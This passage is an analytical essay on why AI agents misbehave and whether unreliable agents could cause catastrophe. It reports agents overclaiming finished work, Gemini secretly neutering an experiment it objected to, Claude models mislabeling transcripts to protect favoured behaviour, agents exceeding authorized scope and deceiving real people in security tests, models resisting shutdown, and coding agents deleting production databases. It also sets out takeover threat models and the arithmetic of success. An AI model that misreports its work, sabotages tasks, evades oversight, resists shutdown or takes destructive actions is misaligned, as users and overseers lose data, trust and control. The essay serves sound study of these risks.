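| Random slip | Unpredictably | Nothing on purpose | Finishes the job, but slips as often next time |
| Trained habit | Whenever the same circumstances return | Whatever its usual summary leaves out | Improves in the circumstances its trainers corrected, but not in others |
| Pursuit of apparent success | Mostly where the work is hard to check | Whatever would make the work look worse | Does the work if the new check requires it, or finds another way to pass |
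| Hidden long-term goal | When it helps the goal and the agent expects to get away with it | The goal, even under direct questioning | Behaves well while someone is watching |

Some false reports look like honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the claims it examined, or 69.3%, as overstating what the agent had achieved. In one case the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project and may not have noticed.

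Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results of Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to take in whole. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. These are the results for four of the models, out of 100 runs each:

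| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The Claude models mostly misled by claiming to have done more than they had, and Grok by not mentioning what it had left undone, which suggests that training shapes how a model reports its work. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about whether the models meant to mislead. They also didn't count how often agents that had read everything said they hadn't, so we can't check whether agents understated their reading as often as they overstated it. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

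### Opus and the unfinished conversion

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The models often oversold their results and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they cheated without clearly saying so. Greenblatt mostly saw this on large jobs whose results are hard to check, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of it.

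Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different method of running tasks concurrently. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

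Several of his observations suggest that the misconduct wasn't random. The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially where a gap wouldn't be obvious, and they almost never volunteered doubts about their work. Other behavior looks like habit, such as Opus 4.5 often wrapping up just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Attempts to correct the agent had mixed results. Greenblatt made it work through a checklist and wouldn't let it stop until it declared the task complete. Sometimes it declared this falsely, or cited nonexistent time limits as an excuse. A separate AI reviewer helped, though the first agent's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. This resembles the pursuit of apparent success, because the agent adapted to each check without always doing the work.

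The models' ready admissions are evidence against a hidden goal. A schemer might confess to small faults to seem trustworthy, but it would also have a reason to avoid such visibly sloppy work. Greenblatt doubts that a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage explains the behavior. He suspects that the models have a general tendency to seek apparent success, made up largely of a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training. If a grader can't see that an agent skipped the hardest part of a task, skipping it may earn a better score than trying and visibly failing.

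He calls this account speculative. It rests mainly on one person's experience of unusually difficult work, and he often couldn't tell a bad motive from a lack of ability.

### How different motives earn the same score

Even a complete record of what an agent did in training might not show why it misbehaves, because reinforcement learning rewards actions, and an agent can take the same action for different reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) base a prediction method on this observation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. To estimate how strongly training favors a pattern, they ask what actions the pattern would lead to and how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence on the finished system.

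Suppose an agent's score on a coding task is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating out of 10 for its report. One of the ten tests is wrong. An honest agent passes the other nine and writes a frank report that earns a 7, for a total of 16. An agent that forces the faulty test to pass and writes a glowing report might get 10 + 9 = 19. Training will strengthen whatever led to the 19, which could be any of these:

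- **Reward-seeking.** The agent wants the high score itself. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as a kind of fitness-seeking, the pursuit of influence over the finished system or of something that leads closely to it.
- **Scheming.** The agent wants something later, such as long-term power, and scores well so that its developers will deploy it with that aim intact.
- **A kludge.** The agent has no overall aim, just one tendency to make tests pass and another to write cheerful reports.

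The differences matter once the situation changes, for example if developers credibly offer a high score for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would take the offer even if it expected them to retrain it afterwards, while a competent schemer would refuse to keep its goals hidden. A kludge's response would depend on which of its tendencies the offer triggered.

We can't judge which motive is likely from the scores alone. A general motive might take up less of the network than many separate habits, and it works in unfamiliar situations, which favors reward-seeking and scheming when training is varied. Habits are quicker than reasoning about the distant future, which favors kludges. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to scheme, so there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers. A commenter objected that we can't conclude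 anything from such counting without evidence about what neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, for the same reason that we can't tell which goals developers will produce by counting the possible ones.

If developers test a model before release and keep retraining it until its visible misconduct stops, they may remove the bad motive, or they may be left with a model that schemes well enough to pass their tests.

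In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen applies this to reward hacking. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as it became more capable, whereas a kludge tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it had never tried. Mallen concedes that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. The model is therefore more useful for showing why a record of cheating is ambiguous than for identifying what caused the cheating.

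### From sloppy work to catastrophe

Although Greenblatt thinks current models lack a coherent bad goal, he expects the problem to be "existentially catastrophic if not solved". His main reason is that companies will probably hand AI safety research over to AI systems in a hurry. Such research is hard to check even when people do it, and agents that make poor research look good could persuade their developers that a far more powerful system is safe when it isn't. He calls a future full of such work "Slopolis".

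He also worries that an agent's idea of success could expand. If companies score agents on how their work looks months later, an agent may learn to interfere with those later checks too. A sufficiently capable agent might eventually take control because that was the most reliable way to keep its results looking good. The same flawed scoring also rewards schemers, so attempts to remove the visible misconduct might leave schemers in place.

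The argument about research is the strongest of these because it needs only behavior that people have already seen, plus heavy reliance on AI. The path to a takeover requires the agents' motives to become much broader and longer-lasting, and Greenblatt attaches many caveats to it.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated, on tasks as close to the limits of future models as his were to the limits of Opus. But he thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on work so hard to judge that experts often disagree.

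Eight months later the evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues found plenty of overselling in newer Claude models, on jobs that were much easier to check than Greenblatt's. They didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so we can't tell from their results whether the rate has fallen. OpenAI has reported clearer progress. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes another test, in which the models faced difficult or impossible tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

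But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. The news site Transformer adds that the model is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well only when it detects a test.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and the other of reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). These results show that a newer model can be less honest about its work than an older one, though they don't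 reveal the model's motive. Greenblatt's forecast has four months left. A large reduction is still possible, but virtual elimination now looks less likely than he thought.

### When a model objects to its instructions

Some misconduct has little to do with looking successful. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated workplaces and deliberately searched for serious failures. In one simulation, an agent had to run an AI experiment it had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that its colleagues would just restart the experiment if it stopped it openly, so it secretly changed the setup to give the experiment no effect, then reported success. It told the truth when the project leader asked pointed questions. The 11 other models sometimes interfered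 too, but they told the team in all but one case.

An agent that wanted only approval could have run the experiment as instructed, so Gemini's conduct is closer to pursuing a hidden goal. But the simulation supplied much of that goal through a written history of the agent's objections. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

A simpler experiment in the same study gives better evidence about motive. The researchers asked models to label transcripts by whether another AI model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, that model had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers varied the sentence explaining how they would use the labels. When they said that non-compliant transcripts would serve as examples of what future models should not do, Claude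 Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they said this about compliant transcripts instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Neither random slips nor a fixed habit of misreading refusals would depend on what happens to the label afterwards. The Claude models seem to have been protecting behavior they valued. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the wrong labels, partly because several models refused to give any label. But with the original definition and an explicit option to decline, some models still gave a wrong label in up to 26.7% of cases. Models from other companies mislabeled far less, but this isn't a fair ranking because Lynch and colleagues had chosen subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

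A value can affect one answer without amounting to a lasting plan. In 13 of 20 runs of a simulation about fraud, GPT-5.5 altered company records to help a founder hide a payment to himself. In other runs it acted against him, and in one it warned his investors after he had told it to stop acting. Both responses were wrong, because OpenAI's rules call for a refusal. A single stable aim can't easily explain why the model helped the founder in some runs and opposed him in others.

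### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no evidence of such behavior in real deployments. By the summer of 2026, agents had acted against real people and organizations, mostly while companies or researchers were training or testing them. METR's independent investigation, summarized in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), found that 700 OpenAI agents had worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

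The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a smaller case from its own testing in its *Incident Report* (2026). Its researchers gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people to try to get harmful code into a public software project. When someone challenged it, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

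AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. The agent persisted, changed its approach after setbacks and concealed what it was doing, so a random slip doesn't explain its behavior well. Unlike the agent with the contracts, it went to great lengths to finish the job instead of just making it look finished. Greenblatt thinks such "overeagerness" may have a similar cause to overselling. Training that rewards agents for completed tasks could encourage both.

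Critics object to calling any of this "rogue" behavior, and Techdirt considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks "rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who gave the agents their tools. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Some of its instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the limits.

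Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, draws a different lesson from the same incidents. Agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorized, at several companies with strong financial reasons to prevent it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent crossed the limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Mitchell is right that the incidents don't show agents rebelling in pursuit of their own agenda. But her summary leaves out what most needs explaining, which is that the agents deceived people without AISI asking them to. It is unclear how far the agents understood that those people were real.

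### Lessons from Nim Chimpsky

Scientists have been misled before by inferring an intention from an impressive story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement about such results faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every training session with his own chimp, Nim Chimpsky, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

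Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in much of the work on scheming, which they say relies on anecdotes, lacks proper comparisons and uses words such as "intend" too freely. In one well-known experiment, the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so its ruthlessness was little evidence of what it would do without that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously.

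Their criticism applies to some of the 2026 evidence more than the rest. Greenblatt's account is largely anecdotal, and he admits to "psychologizing". AISI reports how many runs went normally, but it had no matched set of runs with the filters on. The criticism applies least to the labeling experiment, because the researchers changed the stated consequences while keeping the transcripts the same.

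Some researchers doubt that there are goals to discover. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, since it only describes how well a particular model of goals fits a system. Mallen and Shlegeris could accept much of this, because when they attribute a motive to an AI system, they mean only that doing so helps predict its behavior. On that view, researchers should choose between motives by finding situations in which they predict different behavior. *From personas to intentions* similarly recommends experiments that distinguish between rival motives, along with evidence from inside the model.

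The company with the contracts could run a simple version of this test by giving the agent many batches of 60 and telling it each time that a person will check only the first 30, or only the last 30. If the agent makes random slips, the unread contracts should be spread evenly. If it tends to stop when a job gets long, they should be at the end whichever half the person checks. If it pursues apparent success, they should be in the unchecked half. An agent with a hidden goal would be the hardest to catch, because it might skip only the few contracts that mattered to it, or suspect a test and read all 60.

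## Would an unreliable agent still seek power, and would its errors stop it?

We may be able to predict some of what an agent will do even if nobody can find out what it ultimately wants. If one stranger wants to open a restaurant, another wants to run for mayor and a third wants to sail around the world, we can guess that all three will try to get money. Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

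One such goal is self-preservation. A machine that counts sand may place no value on its own existence, but it can't count after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to resist changes to its final goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software, because an agent that can copy itself could accept the loss of one copy as long as another kept the goal. Money, computing power and other resources would also help with almost any goal. Together with the orthogonality thesis, this suggests that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead an agent to seek power over people who might get in its way.

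Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing instrumental reasons to seek power, so an erratic agent might miss some of them. But it wouldn't need perfectly consistent goals to notice that power is useful. The judges in Sohl-Dickstein's blog post ranked the US Congress among the least coherent institutions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to that post, argues that if Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would probably still pursue useful instrumental goals effectively.

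### From useful to catastrophic

Joe Carlsmith developed the worry into a full argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
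4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk to more than 10%.

In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument needs a much stronger thesis than its defenders have established. He separates three claims, which for power come to this:

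- **Goal realization:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

An agent can find power useful without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

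Defenders usually answer that a misaligned AI would lack these scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. A catastrophic agent would have to care far too little about humanity losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this. He accepts that training can reward the wrong thing. In one case, researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to turn the red brick upside down. But he thinks many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment the argument requires.

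### Counting sheep

Other defenders have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which imply, roughly, that keeping more options open is usually the better choice. Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there, and it cares only about where it ends up. If we assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the 4 in a quarter of the orders. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

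Thorstad answers by adding Dreamland, a set of many connected states with no way out, in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, there are now 100 possible outcomes, and a Dreamland state ranks highest in 96% of the possible orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, harming no one. A defender could say that a sensible agent would see that the 96 states are nearly the same and value them similarly. That seems right, but then we can't infer much from the number of outcomes about how an agent will value shutdown either.

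Thorstad's other main objection is to reshuffling values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers favor some crime. These possibilities don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. As discussed earlier, estimating the chance of a bad AI by counting possible goals has the same problem.

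The theorems also define power as the ability to achieve whatever the agent values. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power in this sense, but it wouldn't have to take any from people. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence and, according to Thorstad, found that agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

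Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and suspects that the concept is too murky to have made any meaningful predictions. This is too harsh on the thesis as Thorstad divides it, because we can look for evidence of whether AI agents pursue power and how far they go.

### Would they resist being switched off?

Some of that evidence comes from experiments on shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time.

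Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when they said they would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one.

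An agent that valued its survival should have resisted harder after hearing that. The models seem to have been trying to finish the math problems, and stopped resisting once they understood what people wanted. This still fits a weak form of instrumental convergence, since staying on was useful for the task. But Thorstad is right that it is little evidence about what an agent would do if its actions threatened humanity. All three models are also much less capable than current ones.

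### What the critics leave open

The best reply to Thorstad is that a catastrophe doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek enormous power. Carlsmith argues only that *some* misaligned systems will. One badly misaligned model could be enough if its developers ran thousands of copies of it and gave it access to important systems, even if most other AI agents were law-abiding.

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that any AI able to do the work people want from it, such as automating a large scientific project, will be well described as acting to achieve goals, because it has to produce a particular outcome and overcome new and varied obstacles. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles could treat a missing password, a spending limit or an off switch as another obstacle. This part of the argument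 is plausible, and it agrees with what training for long tasks seems to produce. The paper also concludes that current methods will give such systems catastrophic goals, a much stronger claim that depends on how training shapes a model's values.

In Thorstad's bank example, he doesn't rob the bank because he cares about other things. A model that can explain why robbery is wrong may or may not care about those things. His objections show that we can't infer catastrophe just because power is useful. They don't show that trained agents will have his restraint, and he claims only that the leading arguments fall short.

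### A gamble that a rational agent would refuse

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, describes how an agent that reasons well would decide whether to "go rogue". It compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success, how much the agent wants the power, how much it dislikes the means, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. In a simple version, the agent goes rogue if

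p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the chance of success, S the value of succeeding after subtracting whatever the agent dislikes about the means, F the value of failing, and N the value of behaving.

Suppose an agent values going rogue successfully at 100 (S), trying and failing at −20 (F), and cooperating at 30 (N). It will go rogue only if its chance of success is above about 42%. People can make this less likely by reducing its chances or by offering it more for cooperating. If they raise N to 60, the agent needs a chance of success above about 67%. An unreliable agent that knows its limits would often behave well because it would expect to fail.

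*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) considers an agent that can't make this comparison properly. The agent tends to seek power, but not because of any calculation about its goals. For example, it may have learned to play a character who likes being in charge, or reinforcement learning may have made gaining control a habit. It is also very good at narrow tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action would help a larger plan. Such an agent could carry out dangerous steps of a plan that has no plausible chance of success.

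Imagine an agent that tries to take over a country by breaking into the control system of its electricity grid and ordering the government to resign. The break-in is difficult, and the agent does it perfectly. The government doesn't resign, and engineers regain control the next morning, but by then several hospitals have spent a night without power. A better strategist would have seen that the plan was hopeless and left the grid alone.

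Carlsmith and Taylor both worry about AI systems that are too weak to take over easily. Taylor explains that Carlsmith distinguishes easy power-seeking, where a plan would very probably succeed, from attempts whose outcome is uncertain. Carlsmith's agent acts only if it has a reasonable chance of success, while Taylor's can act without one, so Taylor expects misguided attempts to become a danger earlier. Better judgment would later prevent many of the hopeless attempts, but an agent that still wanted power would save its effort for plans that might work.

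The two kinds of agent also call for somewhat different precautions. A lower chance of success deters only an agent that can estimate its chances. Offering a reward for cooperation may also do little if the agent seeks power out of habit. Cutting off access to the grid works against both kinds. Taylor recommends more effort to control the options AI systems have, and Carlsmith considers this approach most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent.

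Good evidence supports half of Taylor's argument. METR found that models are much better at work a computer can check than at work requiring judgment, and agents have already broken into real organizations. There is less evidence that models tend to seek power for its own sake. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models said that AI should rule over people, but they were answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. The agents in the incidents of summer 2026 mostly seem to have been trying to complete or cheat on their assigned tasks.

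### Fifty steps

An agent that makes mistakes will find long plans hard to complete. If a plan has n steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds with probability r, the whole plan succeeds with probability r<sup>n</sup>. An agent that is 98% reliable at each step will complete a 50-step plan only 36% of the time. This rises to 61% at 99% reliability and 95% at 99.9%. Carlsmith's agent in the example above needed a 42% chance of success, so improving from 98% to 99% reliability per step could be enough to make a rational agent attempt a plan it would otherwise refuse.

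The result also depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Ten independent tries at 36% give

1 − (1 − 0.36)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.99

or about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If the first failure ends the attempts, because someone notices it and shuts the agent down, the chance stays at 36%. There are cases in between. The table gives the chance of at least one success when an agent has up to ten tries at a 50-step plan:

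| Reliability per step | Every failure ends the attempts | Half of failures end the attempts | No failure ends the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 53% | 99% |
| 99% | 61% | 75% | more than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

Errors protect people only if someone notices and acts on them. In the table, an agent that is 98% reliable and never gets caught is more likely to succeed than one that is 99.9% reliable and has to stop after its first failure. If people caught only one failed attempt in ten, the less reliable agent would still succeed about 85% of the time.

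These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a single mistake ruins a plan. An agent that repairs its mistakes will do better, while one that always fails at the same step will do worse because repeating the plan won't help. Many failures of current models do repeat, as we have seen. Such an agent might still succeed by trying different targets. If a method always works on 36% of companies and never on the others, ten attempts on one company give a 36% chance of success, but one attempt on each of ten unrelated companies gives about a 99% chance of at least one success.

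A plan can also do harm before it fails. Suppose the break-in at the electricity grid is finished at step 20 and some later step is impossible. The plan cannot succeed, but an agent that is 98% reliable at each step will complete the break-in about 67% of the time. If the mistake is caught at step 30, the hospitals will already have lost power.

### Noticing in time

Sohl-Dickstein finds it somewhat reassuring that incoherence is visible. An AI that consistently pursued a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on us, but he expects an incoherent one to look incoherent at every stage of its development, which would give developers time to respond. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that the flaws would be so obvious, and points out that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be incoherent.

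Even an obvious flaw may not alert people who have grown used to it. A company that sees its agent make a hundred odd requests a day may stop investigating them and miss the one that is part of a dangerous plan. Carlsmith adds that oversight may cost too much to apply to enough actions and may be too slow to respond to bad behavior. An agent can make many mistakes during a break-in that takes minutes and still finish before anyone reads the log.

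Developers are also trying to eliminate these errors. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks the gap between AI's capabilities and its reliability protects us from a takeover for now, but won't last forever. He compares language-model agents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo began in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was sunny, and used data from real driving to improve. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. The company worked for more than a decade before opening its driverless service to the public, so reliability can take a long time to achieve. But developers have strong commercial reasons to seek it, and an agent that became more reliable at booking travel or fixing software could also become more reliable at carrying out a harmful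 plan.

Taking over a country would still be very hard. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) treats agents that escape their limits and hack companies as a serious problem, but doubts that these incidents are precursors to AI overthrowing governments by force. He quotes Cotra's opposing view that AI agents could come to run an AI company and its future systems while governments and armies grew dependent on them.

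Much of this disagreement is about how many difficult steps would remain. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps but an 82% chance of completing ten. If people had already given it the access it needed, it could skip many of the steps where it might otherwise fail. Steckler's doubts apply most strongly to an agent that has to obtain all of that access by itself.

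### A large, muddled capability

By Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, an agent can become less coherent and still be more effective:

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose one system has a total capability of 20 and applies 90% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 18. Its successor has a total capability of 100 but applies only 30% of it coherently, for an effective capability of 30. The successor is more effective despite wasting most of its effort, because its total capability grew fivefold while its coherence fell by a factor of three. In general, a less coherent successor is still more effective if its total capability grows by a larger factor than its coherence shrinks.

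People may be an example of unreliable agents that still achieve complex goals. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that humans are a mess but still build roads and helicopters, which are unlikely to appear by accident. On this view, a system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it behaves consistently.

The formula assumes that the rest of the system's effort is merely wasted, but an incoherent agent may also undo its own work, for example by deleting the stolen password it needs for its next step. If the successor applied 30% of its capability towards a goal, spent 20% undermining that goal and wasted the rest, its net effect would be 100 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 10, which is less than the older system's 18. Sohl-Dickstein recommends measuring effective capability by experiment, which makes sense because the conclusion of such examples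 depends on the numbers chosen.

A single product also can't describe every kind of danger. Small lapses matter much more than the formula implies when a plan has 50 fragile steps, because any lapse can ruin the whole plan. But a single break-in may take only one hour of excellent work, no matter how the agent performs the rest of the day.

More capable systems may also get more freedom to act. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025) lists this as one of three reasons the risk grows, along with serious misalignment becoming more likely and AIs getting better at gaining power or causing trouble. Companies now limit what AI can do partly because it makes mistakes, and people check its work where errors would be serious. As mistakes become rarer, companies will have reason to remove those checks, leaving fewer people to catch the mistakes that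 remain.

Redwood Research roughly estimated the risk from hidden misalignment if an AI company made no special effort to deal with it. It judged AI that triples the speed of AI research and development to be as dangerous as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The equivalent chance rose to about 5% for a tenfold speedup and 25% for AI only just able to fully automate the research. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on the details of systems that didn't exist at the time. Redwood Research also considered it certain that a literal takeover would require a very capable AI, since the system would have to outcompete humanity even after escaping its developers' control.

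## Can AI systems with no stable goal cause serious harm?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a code freeze, which forbids any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

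The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates its explanations the same way it generates everything else. The agent also said the data was gone for good. A saboteur might have said the same, but it would hardly have announced that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the claim that the data was gone or didn't know about the recovery tool.

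Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* gives the founder's account of the 30 hours of disruption that followed. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the agent's command at once, although the same deletion made through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it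 had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway recovered the data.

An AI agent with access to a Swedish television production's server reportedly deleted a finished season of *The Challenge* weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026). The backup had failed, so the production team had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

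Companies often dispute the cause of such incidents. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025 occurred after engineers let Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Amazon calls it a "user error". Both descriptions can be true, since the engineers could have been wrong to let Kiro make the changes and those changes could still have caused the outage.

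### What a deletion requires

Some kinds of harm require a persistent aim. To steal from a company for a year, an agent has to keep returning to the theft, explain away the missing money and adjust when the auditors change their methods. An agent that forgot its purpose every few hours would be bad at this.

An agent with access to a database can destroy it with one wrong command if the deletion can't be undone. The Cursor agent seems to have been trying to finish its job, but it needed to hold that aim for only a few minutes, and it didn't need any attitude towards PocketOS. So serious harm of this kind doesn't require a stable goal, contrary to the everyday objection. But these accidents were serious only for the people involved. Whether they could add up to something worse depends partly on how many tasks people give to agents.

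### Once in ten million tasks

If an agent takes a destructive action once in ten million tasks, someone who gives it ten tasks a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see one. A billion tasks would produce about 100. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120, so the agent's developer could predict the total much as an insurer predicts the number of house fires.

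If each of N tasks has a chance q of going wrong, the expected number of destructive actions is Nq, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. With q at one in ten million:

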